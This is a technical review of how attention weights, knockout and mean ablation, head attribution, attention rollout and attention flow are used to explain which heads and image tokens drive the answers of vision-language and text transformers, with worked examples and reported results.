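The team's controls support the timing of the revisits better than the ranking of heads. The team ran them on HallusionBench, a set of questions designed to provoke answers that the image does not support. Blocking attention to the image at the peaks lowered accuracy by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 1.2 points at random positions outside them. Boosting it at likely revisit positions in failed responses raised accuracy by 2.9 points, while boosting it at random positions lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The peaks also coincided with decision steps marked by human annotators 54.7% of the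 time, compared with 17.4% expected by chance.

The team trained a simple classifier on the output of the top ten heads to predict whether the next 20 tokens would be correct. It scored 0.67, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. With ten random heads, it scored 0.54, so the top heads carry some information about correctness, but not much. The team also ran a more direct test by switching the top heads off, and reports that this reproduced most of the loss from blocking attention to the image.

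### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before vision-language models became common, researchers argued about whether attention explains a model's output. The best-known exchange, in 2019, was about recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary. The networks in that exchange read in both directions and then used a single attention layer to combine the vectors at all the words.

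Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. Neither held consistently in their experiments. The average rank correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores was about 0.3 on movie reviews and 0.14 or less on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, correlations between attention and gradients rose, from 0.37 to about 0.65 on the movie reviews. This suggests that much of the disagreement arose because the recurrent network mixed information between words before the attention layer. The same mixing happens before the later layers of a transformer.

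Jain and Wallace's second argument rests on cases like a negative movie review that the network scored 0.01, where 1 means positive. The original weights highlighted the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed other weights that highlighted "was", and the score stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of 0.006.

This can happen if the vectors at "waste" and "was" change the score by the same amount, because moving attention weight from one to the other then doesn't affect it. Brunner and colleagues' example of identical value vectors works the same way.

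In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's findings on correlation but rejected their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text and had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention could be one explanation among several, so finding another did not refute it.

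They proposed four tests. In the first, they set all attention weights equal. On news articles, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention could explain little there. On hospital records of diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. In the second, they retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary anyway. The weights varied a good deal for patients without diabetes, which made Jain and Wallace's alternatives seem less remarkable.

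Next, they trained an adversary, a complete network that made similar predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original's. They found such networks, but the weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had constructed. In the remaining test, they gave fixed weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, this network had an F1 score of 0.753 with the original weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, 0.503 with the adversary's weights, and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights therefore held information about which words mattered. But on a task that separated acute from chronic anemia, the adversary's weights did as well as the originals, scoring 0.932 against 0.931.

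Jain and Wallace's result shows that a heat map is not the only possible account of a prediction, at least for the networks they studied, but it does not imply that the weights are arbitrary. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained weights can be informative, although a word that helps a second network is not necessarily one the first relied on.

The exchange also applies only partly to newer models. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the exchange centred on text classifiers, where even random attention weights do little harm, whereas equal weights make a translation model substantially worse. A vision-language model resembles the translation model, because image tokens can affect the answer only through attention. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argued that the formal arguments against attention as explanation in transformers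 are incorrect. They proposed isolating the part of the attention matrix that affects the output.

Kim and colleagues compared attention in vision-language models with estimated contributions to the answer. Across image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B the correlation was 0.70, so attention weights are a rough guide to which patches matter, although many tokens with high weights were unnecessary. The amount of attention a head placed on the image had no significant correlation with its contribution, which makes it a poor guide to which heads matter.

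## Which heads carry image information, tested by switching them off

An attention map shows which tokens a head attends to, but testing whether the model's answer depends on that head requires an ablation. Removing the whole head would also remove any information it carries between words, so researchers studying image information usually block only its attention to the image tokens.

### Attention knockout

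Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced attention knockout to trace how text-only models recall facts, such as that Apple owns Beats Music. A language model's mask already keeps each position from attending to later ones, and knockout adds more entries to it:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)

M is 0 for a permitted connection and minus infinity for a blocked one, so the weight on a blocked connection becomes exactly zero. Information can still cross in a neighbouring layer, so Geva and colleagues blocked several adjacent layers at once. When they blocked attention from the last position to the sentence's subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the model's answer fell by up to 60%.

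In a vision-language model, the blocked connections run from image tokens to text positions. Blocking them also increases the head's attention to text. In the example with the dog and the grass, head a gives the dog patch, the grass patch and T weights of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. With both patches blocked, T is the only source left, so softmax raises its weight to 1 and the head adds T's own content at twenty times its former strength. If the answer changes, the cause could be either the missing image content or the extra text content.

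Kim and colleagues used mean ablation instead. They ran 100 photographs from COCO, a standard collection with labelled objects, through the model and averaged each head's keys and values at the image tokens. They then replaced the test photograph's keys and values with these averages. The head recomputes its attention weights and still attends to the image positions, but it receives only what the photographs have in common.

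Setting activations to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Image token vectors typically have much larger norms than text token vectors, so *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* also replaced them with an average. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing an irrelevant component can also disrupt relevant ones in later layers, because all components add their output to a shared sum.

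Replacing a head's output with its average is one of several ways to switch it off. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares this with other replacements, including the component's output on a random different input and an optimised constant. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, add that ablation systematically shifts the network's internal values and so does not really remove a component. A head's measured contribution therefore always depends on what replaced its output.

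### What blocking whole layers showed

Earlier knockout studies of vision-language models blocked every head in a layer together, and they disagreed about how image information reaches the answer. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) tested six types of question on LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking nine layers at a time. Blocking the question's attention to the image lowered the answer's probability by about 60% in the lowest layers, and by about 21% around layer 10 for four of the six types. Blocking the last position's attention to the image had little effect, so the information seemed to travel through the question. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) had InternVL2-76B describe photographs and compared the objects it named with those in its normal descriptions. The F1 score was 0.4 when the generated words could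 not attend to the image, and 0 when the instruction "describe the image" could not. But in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing*, blocking the last position's attention to the object's image tokens and their neighbours in all layers of LLaVA-1.5 reduced performance to 67% of normal, which points to a direct route from the image to the last position.

### Switching off one head at a time

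Kim and colleagues looked for the individual heads behind these effects. They studied ten models from the LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Each model had to name the main object in a photograph in one word. The team used 200 COCO images, each showing one main object that the model had named correctly. The question gives no hint of the answer, so the model has to get it from the image.

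The measure, called π, is the correct word's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary, rescaled to be 1 with all heads intact and 0 with every head's access to the image ablated. A logit is a word's score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Ablating one head at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B had little effect. In 80% of cases, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference. Either no head matters much or, as Kim and colleagues suspected, several heads carry the same information and the rest compensate when one is ablated.

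### Head attribution

Their remedy, head attribution, adapts a method that Shah and colleagues developed mainly for image classifiers. It ablates many random sets of heads and fits a linear model to the results:

π(x) ≈ x·θ + b

The vector x has one entry per head, 1 if the head is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The coefficient θ for a head estimates how much that head adds to the logit, and b is a constant. For each photograph, Kim and colleagues did 10,000 runs, ablating a new random 75% of the heads each time (768 of 1,024 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). They fitted θ and b on 80% of the runs and tested the fit on the rest.

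Suppose two heads carry the same information and either is enough, so π is 1 if at least one is intact and 0 otherwise. Ablating either head alone changes nothing, which is the same problem leave-one-out had with the dog's head and tail. But when 75% of heads are ablated at random, the second head is intact only a quarter of the time. The average π is then 1 with the first head intact and 0.25 without it, so ordinary regression gives each head a coefficient of 0.75, the difference between the two averages. With 12.5% of heads ablated, the coefficient would be 0.125.

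Kim and colleagues tried ablating from 12.5% to 87.5% of the heads and found that shares above 50% identified the important heads more efficiently, as this arithmetic would suggest. But a high share favours heads that duplicate one another over heads that work only in combination. If the answer needed both heads, ablating either one alone would reduce π from 1 to 0, while head attribution at 75% would give each a coefficient of only 0.25.

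Adding up the heads' separate effects predicts π better than one might expect for such a nonlinear network. On the held-out runs, the linear model explained 77% to 92% of the variance in π, depending on the vision-language model, and its predictions had correlations of 0.88 to 0.96 with the measured values. But those runs also had 75% of the heads ablated, so the fit is weak evidence about a network with most of its heads intact. In the example of two interchangeable heads, the fitted model would predict a π of 1.56 with both present, when the true value is 1.

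Kim and colleagues addressed this with two further tests. To test faithfulness, in a narrower sense than usual, they started with all heads ablated and restored them in order of their coefficients until π exceeded 0.8. To test completeness, they ablated only the top-ranked heads and counted how many they had to ablate before π fell below 0.2. If two heads are interchangeable, restoring one is enough to pass the first test, but the second requires ablating both.

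Head attribution needed fewer heads for both tests than choosing heads at random, by how much they attend to the image, or by the effect of ablating each one alone. The tests favor head attribution over ranking by attention, because its coefficients come from the same kind of ablation that the tests use. The ranking from single ablations has the same advantage but still needed more heads.

Completeness required many more heads than faithfulness, and the gap grew with the size of the model. A fairly small group of heads can thus produce most of the answer's logit, but after that group is removed, other heads can still produce much of it.

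Other studies have similarly found that a few heads matter most and that other heads can partly make up for their loss. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing a small set of critical heads strongly reduced accuracy, while zeroing a large fraction of the unimportant heads changed it only slightly. In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), a judge model accepted 83% of a vision-language model's captions before ablation. It accepted 81% after the top 5 vision heads were ablated, 78% after the top 10, and 66% after the top 20.

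### What the important heads carry

The heads with large coefficients were mostly in the middle and later layers. Some mattered for nearly every photograph, and others mattered only for certain objects. Similar heads tended to matter for photographs of the same kind of object, even when the object's size and position differed. The same was true of sketches and clip art. Nine rewordings of the question produced nearly the same coefficients, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95.

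To see what these heads add, Kim and colleagues used the logit lens, which multiplies each head's output by the matrix that turns the model's final vectors into word scores. For a photograph of a dog, head 5 in layer 20 gave high scores to "dog" and "dogs". For a doughnut, it gave high scores to "bread" and "cookies". The method didn't work for every important head, and some produced fragments with no clear connection to the picture.

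Kim and colleagues list the top five heads for three photographs. Heads 24 and 13 of layer 14, which located objects best in the earlier study by Kang and colleagues, are not in the top five for any of them. Three photographs are weak evidence, but this fits the earlier suspicion that heads whose maps outline an object may not be the ones that supply its name.

### Attention to the image as a guide to contribution

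Kim and colleagues used these coefficients and found that a head's attention to the image does not predict its contribution. They compared each coefficient with the head's total attention weight on the image tokens, averaged over the text positions. In the LLaVA models, heads in early layers attended heavily to the image but contributed little to the answer.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, obtained a similar result on Qwen3-VL-8B without using head attribution. They gave the model multiple-choice questions about photographs and blocked 100 heads, about 9% of the total, from attending to the image. Their score is how much the correct option's probability fell, minus how much it fell with an unrelated photograph. Blocking the 100 heads that attend most to the image gave a score of −0.002.

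The total amount of attention to the image fails as a guide to which heads are necessary, but attention from the right words to the right region can help. They asked the model to find a named object and ranked heads by the attention from the words of that request to the object's region. Blocking the top 100 heads on this ranking gave scores of 0.116 and 0.126, depending on the images used to find them. These scores were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average of 250 random sets of heads from the same layers. When they measured attention from the last position instead, the heads they found were no more necessary than random ones.

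They also show why one random set is a poor control. In a separate test, they forced heads to attend to a chosen part of the image and measured how closely the answer followed that part. Single random sets of heads scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so almost any selected set could look impressive or useless depending on which random set it was compared with.

A head can attend to the relevant image and still pass on little information about it. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) compares heads that attend to the relevant image among several with heads whose output contains recoverable information about it. Between 35 and 47 heads per model met both criteria, while 53 to 65 met exactly one. The study ablates heads by zeroing their output, because a head can still add something when its attention is blocked. This tests the whole head more thoroughly than blocking attention does, but it also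 removes any text content the head carries, so it is less specific to the image.

Attention weights are a better guide to the contributions of individual image tokens. Kim and colleagues obtained the correlation of 0.70 between the tokens' attention weights and their contributions in LLaVA-1.5-7B by keeping only the top heads needed to bring π above 0.8, ablating random sets of image tokens, and fitting the same kind of linear model. This figure somewhat overstates how well raw attention predicts these contributions, because the attention map gave more weight to the heads and text positions that the ablations had already shown to matter, and a researcher without those ablations would not know which maps to combine.

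A cruder test on LLaVA-1.5-7B also indicates that attention separates useful image tokens from useless ones. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) reports that performance remained stable when text tokens could not attend to the 90% of image tokens that received the least attention. Blocking the 10% that received the most cut performance by more than half on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images. Some of the high-attention tokens that Kim and colleagues found unnecessary were probably attention sinks.

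### Where image information leaves and arrives

Using the same reduced set of heads, the team blocked image information from reaching one text token at a time. Blocking had the largest effect at the final token, a colon, and at pieces of the word "ASSISTANT" before it, which marks the start of the model's reply. The words of the question received almost no image information. When only the important tokens could receive image information, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 97.7% of the logit, and the other models kept between 82% and 99%.

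These percentages are relative to the reduced model. Its π was only just above 0.8, so 97.7% of it is about 0.78 of the full model's rescaled logit. The team may also have already ablated any heads that pass image information through the question. The result still explains why blocking the final token alone does not stop the flow, since image information can also pass through the pieces of "ASSISTANT".

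A few background patches contributed, as well as image tokens over the object. One explanation Kim and colleagues offer is that the vision encoder stores information about the whole image in blank patches, as Darcet and colleagues found. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* gives some evidence against this. Replacing an object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 on average, made LLaVA-1.5 fail on 87% of questions about the object, while replacing the three or so tokens with unusually long vectors made it fail on 3%. However, the objects in that test were small and the questions more specific, so information about the whole image may have been less useful.

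### Redundancy and self-repair

Two heads may do the same work all along, or one may take over only when the other is switched off. Researchers call the second case self-repair. It makes ablation results harder to interpret because the remaining heads no longer behave as they did in the original network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies the first known example of self-repair, in which later heads in GPT-2 Small compensate for the loss of three heads that copy a name into the answer. Two heads that normally suppress copying account for 39% of the repair, presumably because they have less to suppress.

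Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair by comparing how much a head directly adds to the correct word's logit with how much the logit fell when they ablated the head. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Across several families of text models, repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one word to the next, sometimes exceeding the head's direct contribution.

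Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a rescaling step. Before producing word scores, the model divides its final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the division enlarges everything that remains, including the other heads' support for the same word. For one closely examined head, this happened on every word tested with zero ablation, on 98.75% with mean ablation, and on 90.66% when the head's output was replaced with its output from another text. Mean ablation is therefore gentler than zero ablation, but it still usually causes this enlargement.

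Vision-language models can compensate almost completely for losing direct access to the image. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, blocking the last position of Qwen3-VL-4B from the image did not reduce its accuracy at naming objects in photographs. The model normally takes the information directly from the image positions and uses the text positions when that route is blocked. When the text positions held information from one photograph and the image positions from another, with the direct route open, the answer followed the image positions 97% of the time.

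A similar objection applies to head attribution. Its main advantage is that ablating heads in large groups exposes backup heads that single ablations miss. But when three quarters of the heads are cut off from the image, some backups may contribute in ways they rarely do in the intact model. A large coefficient then shows that a head can supply the answer, but is weaker evidence that it usually does.

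### The cost of the method and the limits of one question

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the 10,000 runs for each photograph took about 0.81 hours on a single graphics processor, or about 160 hours for all 200 photographs. Testing every head alone would take 1,024 runs per photograph, while an attention map takes only one. Relevance scores are appealing partly because they can rate all heads with a single backward pass.

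The results also come from one simple task. All ten prompts asked for the same thing, so their agreement shows only that the wording matters little. Other tasks, such as counting the dogs or identifying which is on the left, might depend on different heads. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the findings extend to reasoning or localisation.

There is already evidence that the route changes with the task. Kadir and Sonntag got a score of 0.000 when they blocked their most necessary heads only at the last position, and 0.140, the full effect, when they blocked them only at the question and answer options. Kim and colleagues, however, had found almost no image information arriving at the question. The models differ, but the question format probably explains much of the conflict. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow*, Qwen3-VL-4B relied much more on the text positions to name objects when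 the prompt listed the possible answers than when the question was open. For spatial relations, where the model takes the text route in either format, blocking the text positions from the image lowered accuracy on photographs by 34.9 percentage points.

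## Attention rollout and attention flow

Attention maps and knockout experiments usually cover one head or a few layers, but a patch's content may pass through many positions before it reaches the answer. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace attention weights back through all the layers, using only the weights from a single run of the model, with no ablations or gradients. In attention rollout, a weight of 0.35 means that 35% of a position's content came through that connection, while in attention flow it is a limit on how much could have come through.

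### Multiplying the layers

Rollout first averages the weights of all the heads in a layer, which gives one matrix A per layer. It then accounts for the residual connection. If the rows of X are the vectors entering the layer, and one ignores value vectors, attention adds AX to X. The result is (I + A)X, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of I + A adds up to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve it:

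Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

In this approximation, every position keeps half of its earlier content and takes the other half from attention. For a network with L layers, rollout is the product

R = Â(L) × … × Â(2) × Â(1)

Row i of R contains each input's score for output position i. To get each score, the matrix product multiplies the weights along each path from position i back to that input, then adds up the results. Each row of Â adds up to 1, so each row of R does too.

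In the example with the dog and the grass, halving the weights and adding the residual connection gives these rows of Â:

| Layer and position being updated | P1 (dog) | P2 (grass) | T (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, P1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, P2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Layer 1, T | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Layer 2, T | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The row of R for T then has three entries:

Dog: 0.05 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.2375

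Grass: 0.05 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.2225

T itself: 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54

Raw attention in layer 2 was 0.70 for the grass patch and 0.10 for the dog patch. Rollout gives the dog patch a slightly higher score than the grass patch, because about two thirds of the dog's score (0.35 × 0.45 = 0.1575) comes through the grass patch's position. More than half of the total stays with T's own starting content, which a heat map of the image leaves out.

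### Treating weights as pipe capacities

Attention flow treats the same network as a system of pipes whose capacities are the entries of Â. Whatever enters a junction must leave it. The maximum flow is the most that can run between two chosen points within these limits. Abnar and Zuidema compute it between the output position and each input in turn.

A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The dog patch has three routes to T, with bottlenecks of 0.05 through P1, 0.35 through P2 and 0.05 through T's own position, which add up to a score of 0.45. The grass patch has two routes, with bottlenecks of 0.35 and 0.05, so its score is 0.40. T's own starting content scores 0.60.

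Adding up the bottlenecks works here because no two routes to the same input share a pipe. In deeper networks, routes often share pipes. Two routes with bottlenecks of 0.3 that share a pipe of capacity 0.4 can carry only 0.4 in total, and finding the best division requires a maximum-flow algorithm.

The flow scores add up to 1.45 because each is calculated separately, with the network's full capacity available, so they are not shares of a total. An input's flow score is never lower than its rollout score, because the amounts that rollout sends through the network never exceed the capacity of any connection.

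The two methods differ most on long paths. Ten connections of 0.5 in a row have a product of about 0.001, but their bottleneck is 0.5. Flow therefore spreads its scores over a set of well-attended tokens, while rollout concentrates them on fewer. But flow has the disadvantage of ignoring differences between weights above the bottleneck. In the example, the grass patch's position passes on more grass (0.55) than dog (0.45), but both exceed the 0.35 that T can draw from that position, so the route adds the same amount to both scores.

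Flow also takes much more computation than rollout. With d layers and n tokens, the work grows as d·n² for one row of rollout and as d²·n⁴ for flow. For 32 layers and 600 tokens, roughly the size of a LLaVA-1.5-7B input, that is about 12 million for rollout and 130 trillion for flow. These figures describe worst-case growth, not running times, but *ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb et al., 2023) dismissed attention flow as unfeasible to compute. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber et al., 2022) suggests shrinking the network by skipping or averaging layers and by grouping tokens, which loses some accuracy.

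### The verb-number experiment

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a transformer with six layers of eight heads, which they trained to predict whether a sentence's missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should ignore "cabinets" and choose singular to agree with "key". The model had no attention mask, and a classifier predicted the answer from a special summary token. It was right 96% of the time.

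To measure how much each word mattered, they computed leave-one-out scores, replacing each word in turn with an unknown-word token. The table shows the rank correlation, averaged over 2,000 sentences, between these scores and each method's scores for the summary token at each layer.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
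| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Composing the layers with rollout or flow made the last layer's weights useful again, and both methods did far better there than raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer, where every position still holds only its own word, reached 0.69, so a researcher could have done almost as well on this task without composing the layers.

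In the first layer, rollout differs from raw attention only in the residual term, so its low score there looks odd. Halving all the weights doesn't change their order, and adding 0.5 raises only the summary token's score for itself. The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 therefore presumably comes from the change in that one token's rank.

Abnar and Zuidema also compared the scores with input gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each word's vector. At the last layer, the correlations were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. For DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model used to classify the sentiment of 100 sentences, they were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. Rollout and flow still matched the gradients slightly better than raw attention did, but all three correlations were weak. The DistilBERT test did not include word removal, so its figures are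 not comparable with the 0.71 above.

Individual sentences give some support to both methods. In one sentence that the verb-number model got wrong, both methods gave high scores to a plural noun that was not the verb's subject, and replacing it with a singular noun reversed the prediction. In a blog post about the work, Abnar describes hiding the pronoun in "Mary convinced John of her love" and using BERT to fill it in. BERT predicted "her". Flow gave "Mary" a higher score than "John", while raw attention and rollout did the opposite. Abnar suggests that rollout exaggerates differences by multiplying weights, which can make its scores misleading. The example is suggestive at best, since it assumes that BERT predicted "her" because of "Mary".

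### How much the residual connection keeps

Rollout gives attention and the residual connection equal weight in every layer of every model. In the example, this choice decides which patch wins. If attention gets a share λ and the residual connection gets 1 − λ, the scores become

Dog: 0.2λ + 0.55λ²

Grass: 0.8λ − 0.71λ²

Setting λ = 0.5 gives the scores found earlier. With λ = 0.4, the grass scores higher than the dog, 0.206 to 0.168. The order switches at about λ = 0.48, so the dog's lead depends on a value of λ that nobody measured. Without the residual connection (λ = 1), the dog would lead by 0.75 to 0.09.

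Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, estimated the share from the model instead. If x is what enters a layer, u is what attention adds, and double bars denote size, their estimate is

λ = (‖x + u‖ + ‖u‖ − ‖x‖) / (2‖x + u‖)

If x has size 10, u has size 2 and their sum has size 11, then λ = 3/22, or about 0.14. If both layers of the example had that share, the grass would score higher, 0.10 to 0.04.

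They tested the estimate on ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For each model, they measured how strongly the predicted next word responded to small changes at each position in a text of 256 tokens, and averaged the results over many texts. They compared this profile with three versions of rollout: one without the residual connection, one with equal shares and one with measured shares. The distance between two profiles was the amount of weight that must move to turn one into the other, multiplied by how far it must move as a fraction of the text's length. Over 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average distances were 0.62, 0.60 and 0.09, respectively.

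Using equal shares was thus hardly better than ignoring the residual connection. Small errors in the share compound with depth. Over 36 layers, the depth of several of these models, a factor of 0.5 per layer leaves about one part in 70 billion of what the residual connection carried at the start.

This experiment tests whether rollout finds the right positions on average, not whether it finds the word that mattered in a particular sentence. Herasimchyk and colleagues also replaced the ordinary attention weights, using weights that depend only on position for some models and averages that take value vectors into account for others. All three versions used the same weights, though, so the improvement comes from the shares.

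### What attention weights leave out

Averaging the heads can also change the result. Abnar and Zuidema describe studying a single head by combining its weights with the averaged weights of the layers below. They do not follow the same head through every layer, because each layer mixes the outputs of all its heads before passing them on. In the example, head a gives the dog patch 0.254 and the grass patch 0.274, while head b gives them 0.221 and 0.171. The dog leads when the two heads count equally, but if head a counted four times as much, perhaps because its output was larger, the grass would lead by 0.253 to 0.247.

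A larger problem is that rollout ignores the vectors that the attention weights multiply. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026), which applies rollout to a model that estimates a person's pulse from video, points out that plain rollout amounts to assuming that the value matrix is the identity, so that each head passes on its source vectors unchanged. Suppose that in layer 2 the value matrices discard the dog content at P2 but keep the grass content. The route that supplied 0.1575 of the dog's score then contributes nothing, leaving only 0.08, but rollout would still give 0.2375. Rollout also ignores the feed-forward networks.

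Attention flow has the same gaps, since it takes its capacities from the same weights. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) keeps the maximum-flow calculation but takes the capacities from what it calls an information tensor instead of plain attention weights.

Neither method can give a patch a negative score, because Â has no negative entries. Both also produce the same map regardless of which answer is being explained, which Deiseroth and colleagues blame for rollout's tendency to highlight irrelevant tokens. However, rollout takes little compute and remains a common baseline for image classifiers and vision-language models.

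### Drift toward the first tokens

Abnar and Zuidema experimented on models without a mask and warned that both methods would favour early tokens in models that read from left to right. Weight on later tokens keeps moving back, and any that reaches the first token stays there because that token can attend only to itself.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that without residual connections, all the composed weight converges on the first token as the number of layers grows, regardless of the tokens' content. The proof assumes that the query, key and value matrices stay bounded, which keeps the attention weights from shrinking to zero.

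The effect is large even at ordinary depths. Suppose every later position puts 5% of its attention on the first token in each of 32 layers. Without residual connections, the first token ends up with 1 − 0.95³² = 81% of the last position's score. When rollout weights attention and the residual connection equally, the first token gets 1 − 0.975³² = 56%. In the deeper layers of a model like LLaVA, much of the attention goes to the start-of-sequence token, so the drift would probably be stronger. LLaVA's image tokens enter row by row, so the same bias would favour the top of a photograph over the bottom.

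A residual connection does not necessarily prevent this convergence. Herasimchyk and colleagues proved, under similar assumptions, that the weight still converges on the first token if the sum of attention's shares over all the layers grows without limit, as it does with any fixed share. If the shares shrink fast enough for the sum to stay finite, later tokens keep some of the weight.

*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows rollout maps for six language models, including BERT and Llama-3.2-3B. The maps put most of their weight on a few unimportant tokens and looked much the same for different sentences. Attention sinks probably explain this, because rollout counts the weight on a sink in full even when the sink passes on almost nothing. The left-to-right mask alone cannot explain it, because three of the six models don't have one.

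Metzger and colleagues correct attention flow for position when they apply it to models that generate text. They divide each token's flow by a number that depends on its position, chosen so that every token would get the same score if all the attention weights in the network were equal. This removes the advantage of having more routes, but it doesn't correct for attention sinks, because their attention weights are in fact high.

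### When every output position gives the same map

Even without a mask, rollout can lose track of which output position it is meant to explain. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient of the rollout matrix:

κ(R) = ½ max ‖rᵢ − rₖ‖₁

Here rᵢ and rₖ are two rows of R, the double bars with a subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, and the maximum is over all pairs of rows. For the rows (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the differences sum to 0.2, so this pair gives 0.1, and turning one row into the other would mean moving 10% of the weight. A coefficient of 0 means all rows are identical, and 1 means some pair of rows has no input in common.

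Let v be the average of all n rows. Biccari and colleagues show that for every row,

‖rᵢ − v‖₁ ≤ 2κ(R)(n − 1)/n

The bound holds because the difference between a row and the average is the average of that row's differences from all n rows. One of these differences is zero, since it compares the row with itself, and each of the others has size at most 2κ(R). When the coefficient is small, every output position therefore has nearly the same map, v. The result follows from the classical theory of Markov chains, and Biccari and colleagues do not claim that the bound itself is new.

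They applied it to transformers that predict a person's age from 72 medical measurements, such as cholesterol and glucose, with one token per measurement. The coefficient was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.047 with 5, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. In the 11-layer model, the maps for any two positions therefore differed by less than 0.1% of their weight. The models explained between 68.6% and 69.8% of the variance in age, so their accuracy hardly changed with depth.

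Much of this convergence seems to come from rollout's formula. The coefficient fell by about half with each added layer. If all positions in a layer had the same attention weights, Â = 0.5A + 0.5I would have a coefficient of 0.5, and twenty such layers would give 0.5²⁰, or 0.00000095, close to the measured value. If the formula gave attention a smaller weight, the rows would converge more slowly. The near-identical maps are therefore weak evidence that the model's vectors have become similar.

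The common map still reflects training to some extent. Its entries differed from equal shares by a total of 0.13 to 0.16 in trained models and by 0.018 in models with random weights. On average, 50% to 78% of its six highest-ranked measurements also appeared in the top six of a gradient-based attribution. Across all 72 measurements, however, the correlation between the two rankings was close to zero.

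These figures describe small models of medical data, and Biccari and colleagues computed them after averaging the rollout matrices over all the test cases. Averaging can only bring the rows closer together, so the maps for a single case may differ more from one another. Sharply focused attention would also slow the convergence in other models. For a deep model, it is worth computing the coefficient before reading a rollout map as the explanation of one output position. In a left-to-right model, the first token's row always puts all its weight on the first token, so if the rows converge, they converge on that row.

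### Attention flow and Shapley values

Some researchers prefer attention flow because of a link to game theory. The Shapley value divides a payoff among the players who produced it together. To compute it, you add the players one at a time, record how much the payoff rises when each one joins, and average that rise over every possible order. In the earlier example where a dog's head or its tail is enough to recognise the dog, whichever of the two is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes before the other in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5 and the grass gets 0, whereas leave-one-out gave all three patches 0.

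In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) asked which attribution methods produce Shapley values for some choice of payoff. They proved that raw attention and leave-one-out scores cannot, except in degenerate cases, and that rollout cannot either. For attention flow, they treated the tokens of one layer as the players and the total flow through the network as the payoff, and argued that each token's flow is its Shapley value.

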